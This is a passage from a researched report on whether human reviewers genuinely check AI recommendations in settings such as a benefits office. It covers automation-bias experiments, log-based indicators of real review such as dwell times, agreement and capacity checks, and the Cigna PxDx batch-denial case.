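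Two more recent experiments report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Of their 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it. These errors arose without anyone planting them. But one of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, cut the juniors' most common mistake from 88 readings to 21.

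The 4% and 7% rates can't be compared directly with the 42% because they are shares of different things. The 42% is a share of wrong recommendations. The 4% and 7% are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, and they count only people who started with the right answer. Suppose the benefits office's AI is wrong in 50 of its 1,000 cases and reviewers accept 40 of those 50 recommendations. They have wrongly followed the AI in only 4% of all cases, but their catch rate is just 20%.

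Average accuracy can hide the same problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters. These answers were right 62.5% of the time without help, and 61.7% of the time when raters could choose from up to three candidate answers written by Sonnet, an Anthropic model. However, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items that Sonnet got right.

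In a second form of help, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and left the uncertain ones to the rater. Raters' accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons and don't prove that the help caused the change. They also identified the model's errors from the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from what a rater saw. Still, the drop was similar for both models and both kinds of help.

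### Explanations

One possible remedy is to show reviewers the AI's reasons, which might help them spot a bad recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real entries to a global health challenge should go on to the next round. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

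The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. In the first column of figures, evaluators had not seen it.

| AI's recommendation | Working alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone raised agreement in every row, and recommendations to fail an entry swayed experts about as much as everyone else. Adding the rationale raised agreement further only on matters of judgement. In the benefits office, a written rationale might therefore make little difference when the issue is an outdated income figure, which a reviewer can look up, but it could matter a good deal when the AI argues that a claimant has not made "reasonable efforts" to find work.

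More agreement with the AI isn't necessarily worse, because the evaluators may have been too lenient on their own. They passed 68% of entries when working alone, while the AI recommended passing 42%. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators chose better with AI recommendations, whether or not these came with a rationale, and that the rationale brought no further gain. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, because evaluators given rationales followed more of the wrong advice to reject. Advice to reject counted as wrong if an independent expert panel would have passed the entry.

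SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent prose explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its probability of being right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision in which the differences between the four kinds of AI support tested were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). A study in *Nature Medicine* that month had primary care physicians and laypeople judge images of skin lesions. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), it found that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

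In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 participants acted as hiring managers and saw none, a little or a lot of the AI's reasoning. According to the title, seeing the reasoning raised their trust in the AI and crowded out knowledge that only they had. A caseworker could similarly disregard what they remember from a phone call with a claimant that isn't in the file.

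Explanations did lead to overrides in *Preference for Explainable AI*, where participants acted as loan officers deciding on real loans of $10,000 with an AI's predictions of default risk. Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

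Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* concluded from earlier research that people engage with an explanation when checking it takes less effort than doing the task, which fits these findings. A reviewer can see in a few seconds that an AI has marked someone down for being a woman, but checking a fluent paragraph about the promise of a health project takes about as much work as checking the original entry. For the benefits office, a useful explanation would be "monthly income €1,900, payslip of 3 March" with a link to the payslip, because a reviewer could quickly see if it was wrong.

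In public administration, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions and measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a poor measure because someone who follows only good advice can score as high as someone who also follows bad advice.

### When reviewers reject correct advice

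The heart-sound participants must also have rejected some correct recommendations, because they scored 81% on the first ten recordings while the AI scored 90%. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found the same mistake among specialists. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Unaided, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. This rate improved only slightly with the AI, even though it had flagged every severe case and they could have missed none by accepting its flags. Most of their errors were in a form of the disease with less obvious measurements, and they kept making them despite the AI's prompts.

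The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of accepting wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point.

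An auditor who looks only for deference would miss this failure and might reward it. Colorado's rules, for instance, count a decision that departs from the AI's output as evidence of independent review. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations in the benefits office are wrong, and a careless reviewer overrides 100 at random. On average, only five overrides would correct an error, while 95 would grant claims that the office should have refused. Another 45 claimants would still be wrongly refused.

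### What causes the deference

Reviewers could stop checking an AI's advice after a long run of good suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. But every radiologist had the same start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their accepting wrong suggestions later. The heart-sound trial has the same limitation, because the AI's performance declined in the same order for everyone. Once people trust a system, contrary evidence may not change their minds quickly. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

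Reviewers also defer to wrong advice when it isn't labelled as AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. People wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. The comparison isolates the effect of the label and suggests that a reviewer who first reads a colleague's draft decision would be similarly misled if the draft were wrong.

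Reviewers may also accept wrong recommendations because errors are rare, though this is harder to test. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a proper reading takes six minutes, a reviewer reads for two hours, on average, to find one error. If a better AI gets only five wrong, finding one takes 20 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Bastani and Cachon's argument that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a more reliable system. The argument is convincing, but it is about incentives and doesn't measure how often reviewers accept errors. The heart-sound trial varied the error rate, but only upwards and in one fixed order.

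*Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure more directly by comparing experts' assessments with and without it. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of cases either way, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The result is suggestive at best, because the researchers had to discard some data and relied on descriptive statistics. None of these experiments varied the number of cases, so they didn't test the effect of workload. A reviewer with 60 files to finish by evening may hurry even if no single file has a time limit. The volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme are consistent with workload having this effect but don't prove it.

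Responsibility is the most complicated of the proposed causes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that when AI advice was available, the share who declined fell from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult and follow the AI less, answer more accurately and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

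Marcoccia and colleagues isolated the effect of personal stakes but did not test the effect of sharing responsibility among several people. A reviewer might check less carefully because the AI has already checked the claim and a manager will see the statistics. Measuring that effect would require comparing shared with sole responsibility. The kind of accountability matters too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If an office investigates reviewers only when an override turns out badly, agreeing with the AI is the safest choice for them, however carefully they have read the file.

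### Deciding first, warnings and training

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation is probably the most popular proposal after explanations. Some of Lane and colleagues' evaluators suggested it in interviews. It brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound trial. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so anyone who changed an answer to match it gave up a correct one. Participants who decided first corrected 52% of these wrong recommendations, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it is some evidence against a large benefit.

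Earlier research at Harvard was more encouraging. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that techniques for making people think first helped most with those who already tended to enjoy effortful thinking. The article also warns that users typically abandon systems that demand this in routine work, and refusing benefit claims is routine work. The benefits office might still want its reviewers to record a provisional decision as evidence of independent review, even if this doesn't help them catch more wrong recommendations.

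Shi and colleagues showed raters a list of up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters wouldn't automatically choose its top answer. When the top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed in similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The office could try displaying, next to a recommendation about a self-employed claimant, how often reviewers or appeals had overturned such recommendations. This would require reliable records of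 past mistakes, which reviewers don't produce when they defer to the AI.

In one trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course. They worked on six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The course was far longer than most offices would offer, but because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. *Data Governance for Generative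 and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. That sounds sensible, though the trial didn't test it.

### From the laboratory to the queue

None of these experiments tested caseworkers on benefit claims. The MIT Solve experiment is probably the closest in form, since people screened real applications and mostly had to decide whether to reject them. But its main result is about agreement, and the "right" answer was an expert panel's opinion. In an older study of public decisions, by Green and Chen (2019), participants read a pretrial case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions.

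Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of AI errors in a live queue than in the laboratory. Errors are far more common in experiments. The AI was wrong about half of the 40 heart sounds, and 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong. Participants therefore had many chances to notice that something was wrong, while a reviewer in the benefits office may go a whole morning without seeing an error. An experiment also lasts only an hour or two, and participants know that somebody is studying them. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice.

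Other differences suggest that caseworkers might accept fewer wrong recommendations than the study participants did. The heart-sound participants couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, whereas a caseworker can open the payslips and phone the claimant. An outdated income figure is easier to recognise than a faint heart murmur, at least for someone who compares the two documents. A caseworker with ten years' experience may also know the work better than a student or an online rater knows an experimental task, although in the mammogram study experience reduced the effect without eliminating it.

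The office therefore can't adopt any of these catch rates as its own, and the number of wrongful refusals it estimates would depend heavily on which rate it used. If 5% of the recommendations in its 880 orderly cases were wrong, that would be 44 cases. If reviewers caught 58% of them, as participants did in the last part of the heart-sound trial, about 18 claimants would be wrongly refused after a review with a complete and correct trace. If reviewers caught only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, about 35 would be.

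## Judging from times and agreement rates whether a review was real

The benefits office has to judge its reviewers from signs in its own records. In an example month, the AI recommends 1,000 refusals and five reviewers handle 200 each, following 970 recommendations and overriding 30 in total. They open every file before deciding, so every case passes the check on the order of steps. The log still contains seven indicators of how closely the reviewers looked, but each also has an innocent explanation.

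| Indicator | How to compute it | Innocent explanation for a bad value | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Time from opening to decision, added up over all sittings; report the median | The reviewer read the documents elsewhere | Timed careful reviews of similar files |
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the recommendation, divided by cases reviewed | The AI was right | The AI's accuracy in an independently checked sample |
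| Override rate | 1 minus the agreement rate, split by claim type | There were few errors to correct | The share of overrides that a second caseworker confirms |
| Differences between reviewers | The same measures for each account | Some reviewers get easier cases | Reviewers who receive cases at random |
| Drift over a shift | Median dwell time and override rate by hour since the shift began | The reviewer leaves easy cases until last | The same reviewer and claim type, with the queue in random order |
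| Evidence opened | Share of cases in which the reviewer opened the document behind the recommendation | The reviewer saw it on an earlier occasion | How often careful reviewers open it |
| Repeated reasons | Share of reasons that are identical once names, dates and amounts are removed | The office prescribes the wording | Colleagues' reasons for the same type of claim |

### Why 97% agreement proves little

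Let q be the share of recommendations that are correct, f the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly overrides, and s the catch rate. A reviewer agrees with the AI either by leaving a correct recommendation alone or by missing a wrong one, so

agreement = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − s).

Two very different sets of reviewers can produce the office's 97%:

| Per 1,000 cases | Perfect reviewers (q = 0.97, f = 0, s = 1) | Reviewers who catch nothing (q = 0.98, f = 0.03, s = 0) |
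|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | About 29 |
| Claimants wrongly refused | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Even knowing the AI's accuracy would not show whether reviewers caught its errors. If q is 0.98 and agreement is 97%, the reviewers may have caught every error and wrongly overridden about 1% of the correct recommendations, or caught none and wrongly overridden about 3%. A second caseworker could re-examine the 30 overrides in three hours to find out how many were mistaken. But the missed errors are among the 970 agreements, and if there are 20 of them, a random sample of 100 agreements would contain only about two. Planting known errors in the queue provides more cases for testing whether reviewers catch them.

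Agreement becomes informative when it is higher than the AI's accuracy. The reviewers can't have corrected more errors than they made overrides, so

s ≤ (1 − agreement) / (1 − q).

If the AI is right in 95% of cases and reviewers agree with it in 99%, then in every 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors and reviewers override it 10 times. Even if every override corrected an error, reviewers caught only 20% of the errors. A high agreement rate can therefore show that reviewers miss errors, but agreement rates alone can't show that they catch them, because reviewers may have overridden correct outputs.

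Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, argues that an override rate near zero means either a perfect model or an absent reviewer, and that the second is more common. The post gives no data and doesn't account for chance. If an AI is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer has a 13% probability of seeing no errors in 100 cases, and so having nothing to override, but only a 0.2% probability in 300 cases. An office with few cases per reviewer should therefore combine several months of cases before drawing conclusions from an override rate of zero.

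### Whether there was enough time

A capacity check needs only the number of decisions and the hours worked. Suppose the office is clearing a backlog and reviewer 12 records 210 decisions in a seven-hour day. That leaves two minutes per file, even without breaks or phone calls. If a proper reading takes at least six minutes, the reviewer could have read no more than 70 files properly that day, whatever dwell times the log shows.

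The hours should come from a source other than the case system. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* matched each logged action to a nurse's shift using clock-in and clock-out times, and the office could do the same with its attendance records.

Kovrr suggests a similar comparison between the number of sign-offs and the time available, and calls it a five-minute exercise that settles whether the sign-offs are plausible. The comparison settles this only when the time was too short, and even then the office has to rule out one innocent explanation. Reviewer 12 may have read the files earlier in the week and left the decisions until Friday. If so, the log would show that the files were opened on those earlier days, and the office should repeat the calculation for the whole week.

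The check also reveals when dwell times overstate how long a reviewer spent on each file. If a reviewer opens 30 files at nine o'clock and decides them all by ten, many will have a dwell time of half an hour or more, and the total will far exceed the hour the reviewer spent. The average interval between decisions, two minutes, is closer to the time spent on each file.

A failed capacity check usually reveals a problem with how management assigned the work. Reviewer 12, for example, did not choose to receive 210 files. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, lists a manageable caseload and enough time for each task among the regulator's expectations.

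### A minimum plausible review time

To decide whether a dwell time is too short, the office needs to know how quickly someone can review a file and still notice an error. Multiplying the number of pages by a normal reading time per page gives too high an estimate for long files, because careful people don't read everything. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026), 29 physicians reviewed three patient records of 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages and wrote a summary and a follow-up plan for each. No single record had a time limit. The physicians took 24 minutes and 20 seconds on average, which is less than a second and a half per page even if they had spent all of it on the shortest record. They did this by working from prepared summaries and opening an average of 8.3 original notes.

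A better minimum comes from timing careful reviews of the office's own files:

1. Choose 40 closed cases of different lengths, including some in which the AI is known to have been wrong.
2. Have five experienced caseworkers review them without time pressure, in the normal software.
3. Discard the reviews that missed a known error.
4. For each file length, take a time that nearly all of the remaining reviews exceeded, such as the fastest 5%.

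File length here counts only the pages that the decision depends on. Suppose the fastest successful reviews took 90 seconds for five relevant pages and four minutes for twenty. A minimum of 40 seconds plus 10 seconds per page fits both. The office can then report the share of each reviewer's cases that fall below the minimum. One such case means little, since the reviewer may have known the claimant's file from the week before, but that wouldn't explain 60% of cases falling below it.

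The minimum review time should be based on the faster times in the trial, because people may read more thoroughly than usual when they know they are being timed. Using the average would also be unfair to quick reviewers, since about half of all careful reviews are faster than that.

The same trial shows which documents a careful reviewer opens. Emén and colleagues counted a page towards the opening steps of a review only if it stayed open for at least five seconds, which sensibly excludes documents that somebody merely clicked past. For the office, the number of documents matters less than whether the reviewer opened the right one, such as the payslip when the AI recommends refusal because of the claimant's income. The office should also search the access log from before the recommendation arrived. In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, researchers searched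 the log from three days before a visit to find which earlier notes eye doctors had opened for it. A payslip opened the day before the recommendation doesn't satisfy the office's rule that the file must be opened afterwards, but it explains why the reviewer needed less time.

### How accurate logged times are

Hospitals have studied the accuracy of logged times more than anyone else, because US rules require certified health-record systems to log who viewed which record. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared such a log with screen recordings of 31 clinicians over 91 working days in total. The time between login and logout matched the recordings closely, with a correlation of 0.98. But the screen was idle for 24% of that time, and the true share was probably higher, because the researchers counted only idle periods that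 ended with the system locking the user out.

An idle screen inflates the dwell time. Analysts usually correct for this with a cut-off. If the gap between two logged actions is longer than, say, one minute, they count one minute and treat the rest as absence. But this can badly undercount active time. With a one-minute cut-off, the median active time in the study by Sinha and colleagues was 10 minutes a day, compared with 47 in the recordings. Much of the work in a record is reading, which produces few clicks. In case 0417, the log has no entry between the opening of the file at 09:14:05 and the decision at 09:20:41. A one-minute cut-off would count that review of 6 minutes and 36 seconds as one minute.

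Researchers don't agree on the right cut-off. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 articles and found cut-offs from five seconds to five minutes. Only eight of the articles reported any validation of their measures. The five-second rule comes from Epic, a large supplier of health-record systems, and *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (July 2026) still used it. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) had better grounds for choosing 90 seconds, because a medical student had watched 14 family doctors for 63 hours and recorded how long they paused. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues) concludes that the cut-off should depend on the task. That makes sense for an office where checking a date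 takes one glance and reading a tenancy agreement takes several minutes.

Work outside the system makes a review look shorter than it was, unlike an idle screen, which makes it look longer. Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, call periods of such work "black holes". For example, a doctor may talk to a patient for several minutes before touching the computer, and the log does not record it. The researchers observed 101 visits, estimated the length of the black holes and added them to the logged times. The results differed from the observed times by less than 0.8 minutes, partly because the researchers had adjusted the calculation using the same visits. In the benefits office, a phone call to the claimant, work on a paper file or a junior colleague's preparation would be a black hole. *Exploration of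 Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* gives the example of senior doctors whose logged time is shorter because they only have to sign off a note that somebody else has written.

These studies support using logs for totals more than for single cases. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, the log came within 15 minutes of the recorded time on 83.5% of the days. That is accurate enough to measure a working day, but not a review that should take six minutes. Asking people how long they spent is probably worse. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarises a study of 79 nurses in which the time-stamps matched what observers saw, but the nurses' own estimates did not.

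The office can test its log with a dummy account. In *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, a research assistant at a Toronto mental health hospital worked through ten scripted sessions, with deliberate pauses, in a test copy of the record system and timed every step. The hospital's usage reports differed from these times by 9% to 60%, and by more than 100% for one task that took under 30 seconds. Some of the error arose because the software counted a task under a different heading. A benefits office could script awkward situations, such as reading for four minutes without a click, leaving the desk for ten minutes, or keeping two files open at once. This would take an afternoon and avoid recording any real reviewer's screen.

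Two practices make the remaining error less harmful. The first is to use medians, because a single file left open over lunch can distort a reviewer's mean. SyFI TraceLab, which analyses public records of people working with AI coding assistants, found that the median wait for a person's next message was about 86 seconds, while the mean was around 40 minutes because some people came back hours or days later. The second is to compare the minimum review time with the full time the file was open, without any cut-off. Idle time can only lengthen that total, so if the total is still below the minimum, the office can rule out a full reading in that software and needs to ask only about work done elsewhere.

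If a reviewer handles a case in several sittings, the office should add up the time spent in each, as researchers did in *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care*. Otherwise a reviewer who studies a file on Monday and confirms the refusal in ten seconds on Tuesday looks careless.

### Comparing reviewers, hours and reasons

Suppose the five reviewers each handled 200 cases in a month and made 8, 5, 10, 7 and 0 overrides. At the office's average rate of 3%, a reviewer would be expected to make six, and chance alone would keep the number between 2 and 11 in about 19 months out of 20. The first four results are therefore ordinary, and the gap between ten and five is not good evidence that one reviewer was more vigilant than the other. At that rate, any one reviewer has about a 0.2% chance of making no overrides, and the chance that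 at least one of the five would make none is about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the software assigns cases at random. If the fifth reviewer handles only claimants who never sent in a required form, zero overrides may be right. Kovrr treats a wide spread between reviewers with comparable cases as a sign that some are reviewing and others are not. It can also mean that some are stricter than others on questions of judgement. Checking a few overrides from each reviewer would help tell these explanations apart.

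If a reviewer's median dwell time falls from five minutes in the first hour to 80 seconds in the last, fatigue is an obvious explanation, but many people do the difficult files first. Putting the queue in random order rules out that second explanation. Over months, an override rate may decline because reviewers become familiar with the AI and defer to it, which Kovrr describes as automation bias, because the supplier has fixed a common error, or because reviewers have learned to stop overriding correct recommendations. The office should at least mark the date of each model update on the chart.

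Repeated reasons are easy to count, but they don't prove that a reviewer skipped the files. A reviewer who writes "income above the limit" in 90 cases may have found 90 incomes above the limit. Varied wording is weak evidence of a real review, since a chatbot can rephrase the same reason for every case. A detail that the reviewer could have found only in the file, such as the date of a payslip that the AI's recommendation didn't mention, shows that the reason was based on the file.

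*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. Reasons are useful only if the office asks for both. If only an override requires a reason, a reviewer with two minutes per file has an incentive to agree, because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing means writing a paragraph.

### When suspicion should lead to a test

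No single indicator justifies a conclusion about a reviewer, and checking many indicators produces false alarms. An office that checks five measures for each of five reviewers every month makes 25 comparisons. If it flags any value that a careful reviewer would produce one time in 20, it will average more than one false alarm a month even when all five reviewers are careful.

A workable rule sorts the indicators into three groups: time (dwell time and its drift), outcomes (agreement and overrides) and content (evidence opened and reasons given). The office tests further in either of these situations:

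- **The capacity check fails.** The hours worked were too short for the number of decisions, and the log shows no earlier reading.
- **Two groups point the same way.** In the same period, indicators from at least two of the groups are out of line with comparable cases, and the reviewer's explanation doesn't account for them.

Requiring signs from two groups prevents one cause from counting twice. For example, a reviewer who reads documents in a separate archive will have short dwell times that also get shorter over time, both for the same reason. Kovrr likewise regards a very low override rate together with a very short review time as the strongest sign that review has stopped, and says that neither means much alone. Kovrr's argument again lacks data, but it is reasonable. A reliable AI can explain the low override rate and a separate archive can explain the short review time, but both must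 be present to explain the two together.

The fifth reviewer made no overrides, so if 60% of that reviewer's dwell times are below the minimum, the rule calls for a test. If another reviewer has equally short times but made seven overrides, all of which a colleague confirmed, and opened the payslip in nearly every income case, the office should first ask how that person works.

To test the suspicion, a second caseworker first decides a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, without seeing the first decision. The office can then plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to re-review decisions and overturn them if one reviewer has gone wrong, so the office should be ready to reopen the other refusals. Until the results are in, a suspicion isn't grounds for discipline, and the cause may turn out to be the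 caseload.

The rule will miss reviewers who read every file and then defer to the AI, because their times and the documents they open look normal. So the office should also test some reviewers it has no reason to suspect.

### When an indicator becomes a target

The indicators are most informative while nobody has a reason to influence them. Suppose a manager decides that 97% agreement is healthy and asks every reviewer to override about 3% of recommendations. A reviewer can comply by overriding 3% of them at random. Then f and s are both 0.03, and the formula gives 97% agreement however accurate the AI is. If the AI is accurate, nearly all of these overrides are mistakes.

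The other measures are just as easy to satisfy without a real review. Reviewers can leave an unread file open, spend six seconds clicking through each document, or have software vary the reasons they give. They need not be acting in bad faith, since people with too many files will do what their manager counts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that where managers measure throughput, overriding should not harm anyone's career. An override usually takes longer than an agreement, so ranking reviewers by cases per hour penalizes those who override.

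Managers may be tempted too, because rules such as Colorado's count time spent and overrides in the deployer's favour.

The office can reduce the problem by using the indicators only to choose where to test and keeping them out of bonuses and appraisals. It should tell reviewers what it records and why, but it need not tell them the exact minimum for each file length. It can also look for signs of gaming in the data. Dwell times normally vary widely. If the office announces a two-minute minimum and a month later a third of all decisions fall between 2:00 and 2:10, reviewers are probably timing their decisions to meet the minimum.

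## What records from working systems have shown

Organisations rarely publish the event logs of their reviews. Outsiders usually learn only one or two summary figures, such as the average time per case or the share of recommendations that staff accepted. They get these from leaked spreadsheets, officials' answers to journalists or company blog posts. In a few cases, these figures show that reviewers could not have done what the written policy required. More often, they are consistent with both careful and careless review.

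### Cigna's batch denials

The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for about 50 inexpensive tests and treatments. Software compares the treatment code with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs the denial. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

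At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches, 50 in about ten seconds, so the average is probably the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, not the time anyone spent looking at a particular claim. But comparing the number of denials with the working time available gives a similar answer without any time-stamps. According to the same records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the director had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the roughly 41 working days in those months, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim.

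Health plans managed by Cigna promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". If they are right, doctors signed denials without doing the promised review, because nobody had opened the patient's file.

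Cigna disputes this account. When ProPublica asked whether Cigna's doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description incorrect and declined to give details. In a public reply, Cigna states that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, that it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PxDx, and that the process involves no algorithm or AI. Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal inaccurate in a press release, and in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

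The 94% figure doesn't address the criticism, because it counts claims that no doctor had to see. Whether PxDx is AI also matters little for the review, since the plan promised a doctor's decision either way. Cigna's better argument is that the rule is simple. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have little left to judge.

One of ProPublica's examples counts against that argument, though not decisively. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Because the second doctor also got it wrong, opening the file might not have prevented the original mistake. One case can't establish an error rate, and successful appeals wouldn't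 give a reliable one, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and a federal court let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, though, a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't confirm the figure. A later ProPublica article about a congressional letter to Cigna repeats the now well-known figure, again citing internal spreadsheets, and no one has measured it a second time.

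Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends the patient and the healthcare provider a separate letter after every PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence for this, so the court found that PxDx had played no part in their denials. These patients had to prove how Cigna had handled their claims, even though Cigna held the records. In the Amsterdam case, the company had to provide the proof, and Uber lost because it couldn't show that its staff had contributed anything of substance.

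The remaining claims are undecided. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

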